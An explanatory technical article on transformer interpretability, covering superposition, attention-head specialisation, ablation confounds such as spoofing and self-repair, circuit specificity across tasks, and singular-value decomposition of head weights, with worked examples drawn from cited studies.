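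After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the 120-dimensional residual stream. The subspaces of the five processes overlapped heavily before training and were close to perpendicular afterwards. The processes were independent by design, but the model learned the perpendicular subspaces by itself. The ten dimensions of information could fit in the 120-dimensional stream without superposition. Results were similar in a model with 480 dimensions.

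Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, worked out how attention heads keep these subspaces up to date for a single process with three hidden states. A token's evidence about the current state fades with distance, by a constant factor λ per step, where λ is an eigenvalue of the table of probabilities for moving between hidden states. In trained models, attention to the token n places back was close to λⁿ, so with λ = 0.7 a token three places back gets about a third of the weight of the current one. Simplex (2025), the research group behind this work, described attention with several heads as a sum of specialised outputs. However, attention patterns stopped matching the theory when the first layer had many heads.

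The heads need not specialise. For example, if two processes both have λ = 0.7, and two heads both have attention patterns proportional to 1, 0.7, 0.49 and so on, the model can give each process its own head, or each head can write half of the update for both processes. Both solutions produce the same sums and therefore the same loss, so only the starting weights and the course of training determine which one the model reaches.

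Sharing can also save heads. Suppose the second process has λ = −0.7 instead, which means that evidence reverses its meaning at every step. The required weights are now

process 1: 1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.343, …
process 2: 1, −0.7, 0.49, −0.343, …

Attention weights cannot be negative, so no single attention pattern gives the second row. But two heads can together implement both processes if one attends to tokens at even distances and the other to tokens at odd distances. Each head's OV matrix can use a different sign for each subspace, so both heads add their contributions in the subspace of process 1, while the even head adds and the odd head subtracts in the subspace of process 2.

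*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that some heads in trained transformers specialised in one process, some combined with other heads to update one process, and some contributed to several processes at once. The outcome depended on the eigenvalues of the data, the number of heads and the course of training. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analysed the course of training in a simplified mathematical model, where heads start unspecialised and then align with different signals in the data one after another. In practice, many heads also remain redundant because they learn much the same thing as others.

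The study introduced a measure called effective subspace attention because a single head's attention pattern may look meaningless in such a model. For a chosen subspace, the measure combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV matrices write into that subspace. In the example with even and odd distances, the effective attention for process 1 is the even head's weights plus the odd head's, and for process 2 it is the even head's weights minus the odd head's. These combinations recover the two rows above, although neither head's own pattern matches either row. In the trained transformers, the combined contributions also followed the theoretical prediction when individual heads looked uninterpretable.

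This case is much better for isolating a concept than the opposite pair in the toy model. Ablating the even head would damage both processes, but projecting the subspace of process 1 out of both heads' outputs would stop process 1's updates and leave process 2 intact. To do this, the experimenter has to know the subspace and intervene on every head that writes to it.

Sharing a head becomes difficult when two tasks need different attention patterns. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, studied a head whose output must let one linear readout find the smallest number in a list and another find the largest. Either task alone is easy because the head can give more attention to smaller numbers or to larger ones. But if larger numbers get more attention, the smallest number has little weight in the output, and the readout can find it only if its value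 vector stands out from all the others. Giving many numbers such distinctive vectors takes many dimensions or very high precision. Mixing the order of the attention weights doesn't help because, by a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres, any long ordering contains a fairly long rising or falling subsequence, and the same problem appears there.

For lists of n numbers between 1 and M, Hsu and Xu proved that a single head doing both tasks needs a dimension that, multiplied by the number of bits per entry, is at least roughly the smaller of √M and n/2. Two heads, one for each task, need only about 8 ln M dimensions each. This is a large difference when M is large, but the bound hardly constrains ordinary heads. With 64 dimensions and 16 bits, the product is 1,024, so the bound rules out a single head only for lists of more than about 2,000 numbers from a range of more than a million. The theorem shows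 that some combinations of tasks favour separate heads, but it does not rule out a real head handling a few unrelated concepts.

### Other causes, and how to tell them from superposition

A researcher looking at a single neuron cannot distinguish superposition from perpendicular features that are tilted relative to the neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that the activation function may encourage features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. The two cases differ across the whole layer. If the features are only tilted, some rotation of the activations gives each feature its own coordinate. Under superposition, no rotation can do this, and activating one feature always changes the readings for some of the others.

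Linear methods cannot separate concepts that a neuron encodes by how strongly it fires. The 2024 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes such a neuron in a one-layer model. Training penalised the model for activating many neurons, and the MLP output replaced the residual stream instead of being added to it. The neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". No other neuron distinguished the two cases, yet the model predicted words such as "was" and "had" after weak activation and "acy" after strong activation.

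The output layer can read such a code even though it is linear up to the final softmax. Suppose a neuron's activation x is 1 for concept A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and the logits for the matching answers are x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8. The logits are then 1, 0 and −3 at x = 1, 2, 3 and 2 at x = 2, and 3, 6 and 7 at x = 3, so the correct answer has the largest logit each time. All three concepts use one direction, so no subspace separates them.

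A researcher can detect a code that depends on activation strength by gradually increasing the activation along one direction and watching the output. With such a code, the prediction will switch from one concept to another, whereas if each feature has its own direction, a stronger activation should mostly mean more of the same concept. The known example comes from a model that the researchers had severely restricted, and they mention it as a warning against forcing activations to be sparse. It shows that such codes are possible, but not that they are common in ordinary models.

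Two features can start on the same neuron by chance, even when a layer has more neurons than features. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 100 features, and random starting weights tie each feature most closely to one neuron. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so we should expect about five pairs to do so, even though at least 900 neurons start with no feature. Lecomte and colleagues argued in 2023 that training can strengthen these accidental overlaps instead of removing them, for example when a penalty on activations pushes each feature towards a single neuron.

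Adding capacity and retraining can help distinguish superposition from accidental sharing. Superposition should become unnecessary once every feature can have its own dimension. Accidental sharing declines more slowly, because doubling the number of neurons only halves the expected number of shared pairs. Retraining with different starting weights also helps, because accidental pairs should change from run to run while many neurons stay unused.

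Some evidence suggests that starting weights matter for attention heads. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared models with different random initialisations and found that heads in the middle layers varied the most, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. Adding weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made the heads more consistent. This suggests that which head does which job is partly arbitrary, but it doesn't show that chance makes any particular head polysemantic.

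Finally, the model may be reusing one operation, as seems to happen with the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Such a head does not need to distinguish an exam question from a dialogue. Under superposition, by contrast, the model must distinguish the features, and their overlap causes errors that it has to filter out.

An interchange intervention could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could take the head's query from a multiple-choice question and insert it while the model processes a dialogue. If the head performs one general operation, it should still attend to the relevant part of the dialogue. If it stores separate rules in superposition, it should mostly fail to do so. Larger models should also differ depending on which explanation is right, because extra dimensions would let a model separate superposed features but would create no pressure to split an operation that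 already works for every case.

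## Why does ablating one component disturb unrelated concepts?

Ablating a head that encodes two concepts removes both. Ablation can also damage concepts that the component does not represent, because every task depends on the component or because the value that replaces its output disrupts later layers.

### The arithmetic of a shared head

Suppose a head writes 3a when a text contains concept A, 2b when it contains concept B, and nothing otherwise, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. No text contains both concepts. Zero ablation removes 3a from the head's output on every text with A and 2b on every text with B.

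Suppose also that A occurs in 1% of texts and B in 20%, and that the damage to the model's predictions is proportional to the length of the vector removed. The average damage is then

0.01 × 3 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43

B accounts for 93% of the head's average importance on ordinary text, even though the head writes A more strongly. Researchers who rank heads by this average would therefore learn mostly about B. If they tested only texts with A, they would measure a damage of 3 and miss the effect on B.

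Mean ablation over all texts replaces the head's output with 0.03a + 0.4b. On texts with A, the model loses nearly all of 3a and receives a weak false signal of B. On texts with B, the amount of b falls from 2 to 0.4, a loss of 80%. The model also receives the weak false signal of B on the other 79% of texts, where the head normally writes nothing.

The effect of ablation also depends on the reference set. If every text in the set contains A, the average is 3a, so ablation changes nothing on texts with A and the head appears irrelevant to A. If half the texts contain A and none contain B, the average is 1.5a. Ablation then removes the head's information about whether A is present, as the researchers intend, but it also removes all of 2b from texts with B.

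Removing only the part of the output along a would delete 3a and leave 2b unchanged. This is easy here because we chose a and b, but in a real head researchers have to find them.

### Are circuits of whole components specific to a task?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much ablating one task's circuit damages performance on other tasks. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions, completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

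To find the components that matter for an example, the researchers paired each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer. Patching every component separately would have been slow, so they used two approximations. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) multiplies the change in a component's activation between the two prompts by the average gradient of the correct answer's log-probability at several points between them. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces that gradient with a signal from a modified backward pass.

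For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the top 10% of components as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these. They then calculated three quantities:

reuse = average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit

necessity = (accuracy after ablating a random set − accuracy after ablating the circuit) / original accuracy

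specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit

The random set contains no circuit components and is meant to match the circuit in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks. The researchers repeated everything with single MLP neurons as the units. The table gives the median reuse and the averages of the other measures.

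| Units and method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. But a task's neuron circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example, so we can learn little from it about how the model solves the task in general. For the Mary-and-John task, ablating the neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

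The result for components partly reflects how large the circuits are. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the circuits EAP-IG found in it had about 24 components, almost all of them MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for addition included all 28 MLP blocks. Few models could do anything after losing that many MLP blocks, so accuracy may fall to the same floor whichever task's circuit is ablated. In that case, a gap near zero doesn't show that the components do the same job in both tasks. The necessity figures have a related problem, because too few MLP blocks remain outside such circuits to build a properly matched random set.

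RelP selected more heads in the two Gemma models, where the gap rose to about 13 points, but the gap stayed near zero in the Llama and Qwen models. The two methods also identified different components as important. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either), lower than the average overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

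Li and Subramani then used stricter circuits, containing only components that appeared in every example. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components both tasks used from those only one used. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task generally hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. A set of whole components can therefore be fairly specific to one task, but this was true for only one of the six tasks.

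In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head sent 76% of its attention from the last position to the beginning-of-text token, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another attended mostly to the body of the prompt, particularly to digits in addition problems and names in the Mary-and-John sentences. The third attended to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These heads appear to do general work, but the researchers did not analyse what the MLP blocks do.

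SAE features gave nearly the same result as neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while component reuse was at least 91% on every task. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits.

The Mary-and-John task shows why features recur so little. Ablating the 256 features in that task's circuit left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's top features sharply lowered the probability of the correct name. The researchers concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between sentences.

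### Three explanations of the damage

The component may hold several distinct concepts, possibly in superposition. For example, the head that writes 3a and 2b does so in orthogonal directions. The component may instead perform a general operation that every task needs. Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks store knowledge and convert tokens into a form that later layers can use. If so, ablating them would harm any task. Finally, the replacement value may push later activations outside their normal range. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that ablation can produce internal states that no input would produce and that training did not prepare the model to handle.

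Removing any large part of a model does some harm, so researchers often compare an ablation with removing a random set of components of the same size. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1% of units most responsive to each of a range of grammatical phenomena. Replacing their activations with an average value reduced performance by 7.88%, while doing the same to random units reduced it by 5.82%. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing a chosen type of component from Qwen3.5-0.8B hurt its text predictions less than removing the same number of random layers, though the random results varied a lot.

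A random set has a different position in the model and changes the residual stream by a different amount. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, kept both fixed. They studied image classifiers, using mean ablation, which replaces a block's output with its average. This is equivalent to adding a vector, the average output minus the actual output. For the control, they shuffled the entries of this vector before adding it, which preserves its length but not its content.

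In MambaVision-T, which combines attention with another type of layer, the real and shuffled ablations did almost equal damage, partly because ablating a single block did little damage at all. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention to move information between positions, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled one. The content of a block's output therefore mattered much more in DeiT-Small. This control separates the effect of that content from the general effect of disturbing the model at that point, but it doesn't show whether the content concerns one concept or many tasks.

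Mean ablation usually keeps activations closer to their normal range than zero ablation does. When Li and Subramani switched from zero to mean ablation, the specificity gap for EAP-IG component circuits stayed small, so zero ablation alone does not explain the result. But mean ablation can add its own false signals, such as the 0.4b that the example head adds to texts without B.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that the component provided. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the text. If another constant or a random replacement does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing, since all of these replacements remove the same information.

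For the median component on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. So about two thirds of a typical component's apparent importance under mean ablation came from the replacement value. This was one task in one small model, but it suggests that off-range activations could account for part of the damage that Li and Subramani measured. The best constant also depends on the texts used to find it. For the example head, a constant chosen only on texts with A would be 3a, which does no damage to A but a lot to B.

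None of these controls can distinguish shared concepts from a general operation. To do that, researchers have to remove only part of the component. If removing that part affects one task and spares another, the component holds things that can be separated. The neuron results show that this is often possible. But in Gemma 2 2B, ablating another task's neuron or feature circuit still reduced accuracy on addition and three of the multiple-choice tasks by 26% to 31%. This damage could come from general operations or from concepts that overlap even within these smaller units.

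### Self-repair hides some of the damage

Ablation can also understate what a component does, because later parts of the model sometimes make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The standard example is the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small, which other heads largely replace after ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the name movers together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

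Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect and the drop in the correct token's logit when the head is ablated. The direct effect is how much the head's output adds to that logit without passing through later components. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, mainly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and for some tokens the logit rose after ablation.

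Part of the effect comes from layer normalisation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains becomes larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Another part of the self-repair comes from later components that normally counteract the head. Suppose the head adds 1 to a logit, and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in GPT-2 Small that reduce the logits of words the model is already predicting. These heads account for 39% of the self-repair when the name mover heads are ablated.

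In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), later components that oppose earlier ones explain most of what looks like repair after an ablation. The researchers asked four language models whether statements were true and identified one or two neurons in each that carried about half the effect on the answer. They gradually changed the signal in these neurons from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer, and measured how 81 later neurons and directions responded. The response was nearly linear in 68 cases, and 52 of these opposed the original neurons. This opposition was present before any ablation, so the ablation did not have to trigger it. The evidence covers only one type of question, and normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect there.

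The same study shows that zero, mean and resample ablation each change the signal by an amount that varies between inputs and that the experimenter does not choose. For example, mean ablation may remove the true-or-false signal on average but reverse it for a particular statement.

Self-repair can make a component look specific to the wrong concept. Suppose other heads can supply A when the example head fails, but none can supply B. Ablating the head would leave A almost intact and damage B, so researchers might conclude that the head serves only B. Kadem and Zheng argue more generally that a component's importance is not fixed if the effect of removing it depends on which other components are present.

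To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablated each head except the name movers twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect of ablation grew. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, their method's figure was about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

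### The case for selecting whole heads

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, present some of the best evidence that whole heads can be useful units for controlling a concept. Their method, Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD), represents a concept as a vector v. This can be an SAE feature or the average residual stream on prompts that involve the concept, sometimes with the average on contrasting prompts subtracted. The score of each head is

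score = average of cos(head output, v) over prompts with the concept

where cos is cosine similarity. Su and colleagues select the 3 to 10 heads with the highest scores and multiply their outputs by a number s. Values above 1 strengthen the heads' contributions, and −1 reverses them.

Setting s to −1 for five heads selected for the concept "French" in Gemma-2-2B-IT reduced the share of answers in French from 85.35% to 1.66% on 3,188 questions in French. Changing the SAE feature directly reduced it to 3.98% at best, so for this concept, intervening on five whole heads worked slightly better than using a single learned direction.

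The researchers measured side effects most carefully for reasoning. They built the concept vector from 100 grade-school maths problems and scaled up five heads in each of two models, by 1.4 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.2 in Gemma-7B. The results, in percentage points, were

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | +0.83 | +2.35 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | −0.08 | +0.41 |
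| HumanEval+ (coding) | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | −1.8 | +1.0 |

On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, the Llama model's score fell by 0.07. These side effects are small, but the intervention was also small, and a model may tolerate it even if the heads aren't specific to reasoning. Multiplying the example head's output by 1.4 changes 3a to 4.2a and 2b to 2.8b, so it scales A and B equally. The Llama model also lost more on one coding test than it gained in maths.

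Reversing the heads had clearer side effects. After Su and colleagues reversed the five heads selected for "San Francisco", they asked Gemma-2-2B-IT for five cities in California. The model listed New York City, London, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Antonio. Only Los Angeles is in California, so the reversal had affected more than "San Francisco". The researchers suspect that the SAE feature covered several related concepts. In an image classifier, reversing three heads could stop the model from recognizing a chosen label, but for some labels it also raised the error across all images. They suggest that the model was confusing similar categories.

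The SAMD score uses only prompts with the chosen concept, so it cannot show whether a head also encodes other concepts. On texts with A, the example head writes 3a, which has a cosine similarity of 1 with a. The head therefore gets the highest possible score for A, even though it writes 2b on a fifth of all texts. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations and may select too many or too few heads.

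### Side effects of editing weights

Multiplying a head's output by s is equivalent to multiplying its matrix W_O by s, so changing the weights can make the intervention permanent. The change then affects every text the model processes, including texts no one tested.

Methods for editing facts often change MLP weights instead. Suppose an editor wants a block to add a vector d whenever its neuron activations match a pattern k, where k has length one. Adding the matrix dkᵀ to W_out does this. But for any other activation vector n, the block's output changes by

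(k · n) d

The edit affects an activation k unless k is perpendicular to n. If another concept produces activations with k · n = 0.3, it receives 30% of the edit. How much the edit disturbs unrelated concepts therefore depends on how much their activations overlap with n, as it does when removing a direction.

Li and Subramani infer that editing a matrix to change one fact may affect other behaviours, since many tasks rely on the same MLP blocks. They did not edit any weights, but they cite two 2023 results that fit this concern. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that editing methods can change more than the intended fact. Hase and colleagues found that the layer where causal tracing (a form of activation patching) locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. Li and Subramani add that their results apply less directly to interventions on directions in activation space,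 which leave the rest of a component's output in place.

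## Do the singular directions of a component's weights do separate jobs?

To remove one concept from a head and keep the others, researchers have to know which directions to remove. They can look for these directions in the head's weights using singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into perpendicular directions and needs no texts or labels. Several groups have found that a head often uses only a few of these directions on a given task, but the evidence that each direction does one job is much weaker.

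### How SVD splits a matrix

A head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors Mxⱼ, where M = W_O W_V is the head's OV matrix. SVD rewrites M as

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂, … are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are u₁, u₂, …. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are positive and ordered from largest to smallest. Term k maps a vector x to σₖ(vₖ · x)uₖ. The dot product vₖ · x is how far x points along vₖ, and the output is that amount, multiplied by σₖ, along uₖ. Each term has rank one, and the number of terms equals the rank of M, which is at most 64 for a head in GPT-2 Small.

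The matrix with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) has two singular directions. The first reads (0.6, 0.8) and writes (1, 0), with a singular value of 10. The second reads (0.8, −0.6) and writes (0, 1), with a singular value of 5. The input (1, 0) has dot products of 0.6 and 0.8 with the two read vectors, so the output is 10 × 0.6 = 6 along the first axis and 5 × 0.8 = 4 along the second. Setting the singular value of 5 to zero changes this output to (6, 0) but leaves the output for the input (0.6, 0.8) at (10, 0).

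The QK part of a head splits in the same way. Before scaling, the attention score between positions i and j is xᵢᵀ W_QᵀW_K xⱼ, which SVD turns into

σ₁(u₁ · xᵢ)(v₁ · xⱼ) + σ₂(u₂ · xᵢ)(v₂ · xⱼ) + …

A term is large only if the attending token has a large component along uₖ and the attended token has one along vₖ.

In an MLP block, the activation function g comes between W_in and W_out, so researchers have to decompose the two matrices separately. The singular directions of W_in are also less independent than those of an OV matrix. The contributions from W_in's directions add up before g is applied, and g(a + b) usually differs from g(a) + g(b), so deleting one direction can change the effect of another.

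### How many directions does a task need?

Ahmad and colleagues used SVD to find the directions that GPT-2 Small needs for three tasks: the Mary-and-John task, a greater-than task and a pronoun task. In the greater-than task, the model must continue "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with two digits above 14. In the pronoun task, it continues sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she".

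They first folded the biases into the matrices so that SVD would cover them too. Computing Wx + b gives the same result as adding b to W as an extra column and multiplying by x with an extra entry of 1. After this step, each head has 64 QK directions and 65 OV directions, and each MLP block has about 1,500, for a total of roughly 37,000 in the model.

Next, they gave each direction a mask value mₖ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its singular value. In the OV and MLP matrices, the missing share, 1 − mₖ, came from the model's activations on a similar prompt with a different answer, as in an interchange intervention. In the QK matrices, they simply dropped it, because mixing two prompts in one attention score could give misleading results. They kept the weights fixed and trained only the masks, to minimise

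KL(p ‖ pₘ) + λ Σₖ mₖ

Here p is the original model's distribution over next tokens and pₘ is the masked model's. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two are and is zero when they are the same. The second term penalises every direction that stays switched on.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, masked model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
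| Mary and John | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not given | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Exact match seems to be the share of prompts on which the masked and full models give the same top answer. Masking did little harm to performance on the pronoun task, but it lowered accuracy on the Mary-and-John task by nine points. On the greater-than task, the two models gave the same top answer only a third of the time. This may overstate the harm from masking, since two different years can both be correct, but there is no accuracy figure to check this.

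Even the successful masks keep many directions. For the Mary-and-John task, the remaining 9% is about 3,200 directions, or around 20 per head and MLP block on average. That is far more than the handful of concepts a person would name in describing the task.

The learned masks reproduced the model's behaviour much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values, or random ones. A direction can have a large singular value and still matter little to the choice of pronoun. One direction in head 11.7 has a singular value of 22, far above the other pronoun directions the researchers list, and it promotes words such as "her" and "herself". But the head uses it almost equally whether the answer is "he" (average coefficient 0.755) or "she" (0.774), and its mask value fell to nearly zero. The words it promotes, taken alone, would wrongly suggest that the model uses it to choose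 "she".

### The directions in head 9.6

Ahmad and colleagues looked most closely at head 9.6, one of the name movers. They described three of its QK directions, which they call S1, S7 and S28.

S1 scores the first token of the text far higher than any other token. S7 separates entities from actions. Names and other entities averaged +3.52 on it, and action words averaged −4.44. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", "Jerry" scored 2.87 and "went" scored −4.33. S28 picks out named entities, especially when they first appear. "Kevin" scored 5.22 at its first mention and 2.07 at its second, while "the" scored 0.50. The learned mask values were 0.53 for S1, 0.64 for S7 and 0.97 for S28.

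The label "entity salience" fits S28 only roughly, because the word "and" scored between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than the second mention of "Kevin". The descriptions of the directions also come from activation patterns, not from removing each direction and measuring what the head can no longer do.

All three directions contribute to the same attention score, which is a bigger problem for the idea that they do separate jobs. S7 and S28 both raise attention to names. S1 raises attention to the first token, where heads commonly attend when they have nothing to copy. The three directions look like criteria for a single decision about which name to copy. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is different, since newlines, years and split words require different outputs.

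Several directions can meet the same criterion. On the greater-than task, Ahmad and colleagues found five directions in head 9.1 with mask values of 1.00 that usually gave their highest score to the last two digits of the year in the prompt. Each did so on between 73% and 100% of prompts. A sixth direction did so on 91%, but its mask value was close to zero. The penalty on mask values discourages keeping a direction that others can replace, so the full model could still use a direction whose value is near zero.

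The researchers' best causal evidence comes from OV directions in the pronoun task. For example, one direction in head 9.7 promotes "he" and "his", and its coefficient averages +0.115 in sentences about men and −0.453 in sentences about women. For each gender direction, they replaced the coefficient with its average for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". When they also doubled the strength of the directions, the figures rose to 100% and 67%, and at five times the strength every prediction changed.

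So these directions influence the choice of pronoun. But at their normal strength they explain "he" much better than "she", and the complete reversals depend on values well outside the normal range. The results also cover only the two pronouns, so they don't show whether other concepts were unaffected.

### Why attention runs through few directions

Franco and Crovella (2024) had earlier found something similar in attention scores. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, they split the scores of heads in GPT-2 Small into their 64 terms. For cases where a head gave more than half its attention to one token, they counted the terms that mattered, setting aside as noise the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 5, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the last four sum to −0.5 and count as noise, so only the 5 and the 3 matter.

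Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. The pattern appeared on ordinary text as well as on the Mary-and-John sentences. The number of terms depended on what the head does. A head that attends to the previous token used mainly one direction, while a head that looks for identical tokens used a broad set, which makes sense because it has to compare tokens in every respect. Franco and Crovella concede that their rule for separating signal from noise may keep too many terms.

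They explain the small numbers with a fact about matrices. Suppose a head must give a high score when a token with vector x attends to a token with vector y. Among rank-one matrices of a given norm, the one proportional to xyᵀ gives this pair the highest score, and it reads exactly x on one side and y on the other. Training could therefore build a term of this form into the QK matrix. If the head has to recognise several pairs whose vectors are perpendicular, each pair can have its own term.

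Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested this by adding an attention head to the toy model of superposition. They trained the head to attend when one feature was present in the attending token and a matching feature was present in the attended token. During training, the singular directions aligned with these features, the most important pair first, and the features the head used became perpendicular to the rest. They proved that for a single pair, the match is exact when the model's features are spread evenly in all directions.

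Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theory in Pythia-160M, a small open model. One to four singular directions typically accounted for a head's attention in the Mary-and-John task. This pattern emerged during training and disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the directions while keeping the singular values the same. This is good evidence that the singular directions are better than an arbitrary choice.

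Heads also send information to each other through such directions. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied four heads in GPT-2 Small that stop a name mover from copying the repeated name ("John" in the original example). In each head, one OV direction matched far better than the others with what the name mover reads. Deleting that direction usually reduced the name mover's attention preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%, though the effect was weak in one of the four heads.

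### Does each direction represent one concept?

The best candidate for a head with unrelated jobs along separate directions comes from *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to describe the top three singular directions of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. In one head, a QK direction connects words about festivals with words about holidays and seasons, so that "pumpkin" attends to "Halloween". Another connects phrases such as "from [place]" with abbreviations such as "NY" and "TX". Deleting the holiday direction weakened the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". Showing that the two jobs are separate would also require checking that the head's attention to places stays the same.

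Cho and colleagues warn that automatic methods can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions. Many of the singular directions also scored zero, meaning that the description did not predict when the direction was active.

Even with better descriptions, singular directions can't isolate every feature in superposition. They are perpendicular to each other, and the rank of the weight matrix limits their number, so there can't be one for each feature. Two features can't both line up with singular directions unless they are perpendicular. If they aren't, deleting the direction that matches one also damages the other.

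Franco and Crovella accept this point. They expect a feature to be a combination of a few singular directions, which would let a head recognise more features than it has dimensions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) similarly builds candidate signals from singular directions, separately for each case of a head attending to a token. Cho and colleagues also concede that a singular direction may encode several features, and that one feature may need several directions. Ahmad and colleagues assume that singular directions correspond to meaningful operations, but they write that this assumption "lacks formal justification" and that a task may depend on many weaker directions.

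The toy model suggests that less important features are more likely to share a singular direction. When Franco and colleagues gave a five-dimensional head up to ten pairs of features to recognise, the most important pairs still had their own singular directions. The least important ones all shared the direction with the smallest singular value, so the head could not distinguish them. If this result carries over to Pythia, important concepts may have their own directions, but directions with small singular values are the most likely to be shared by several features. In Pythia, those directions often made the largest contributions to attention.

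Alignment can also be only approximate. Judging by SAE features, GPT-2's features are not spread evenly in all directions. When the researchers built a similar unevenness into the toy model, the average cosine similarity between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75. They consider this good alignment. It probably is for finding a feature, but it is much less good for removing one, because projecting out a direction that has a similarity of 0.75 with a feature leaves about two thirds of the feature's length.

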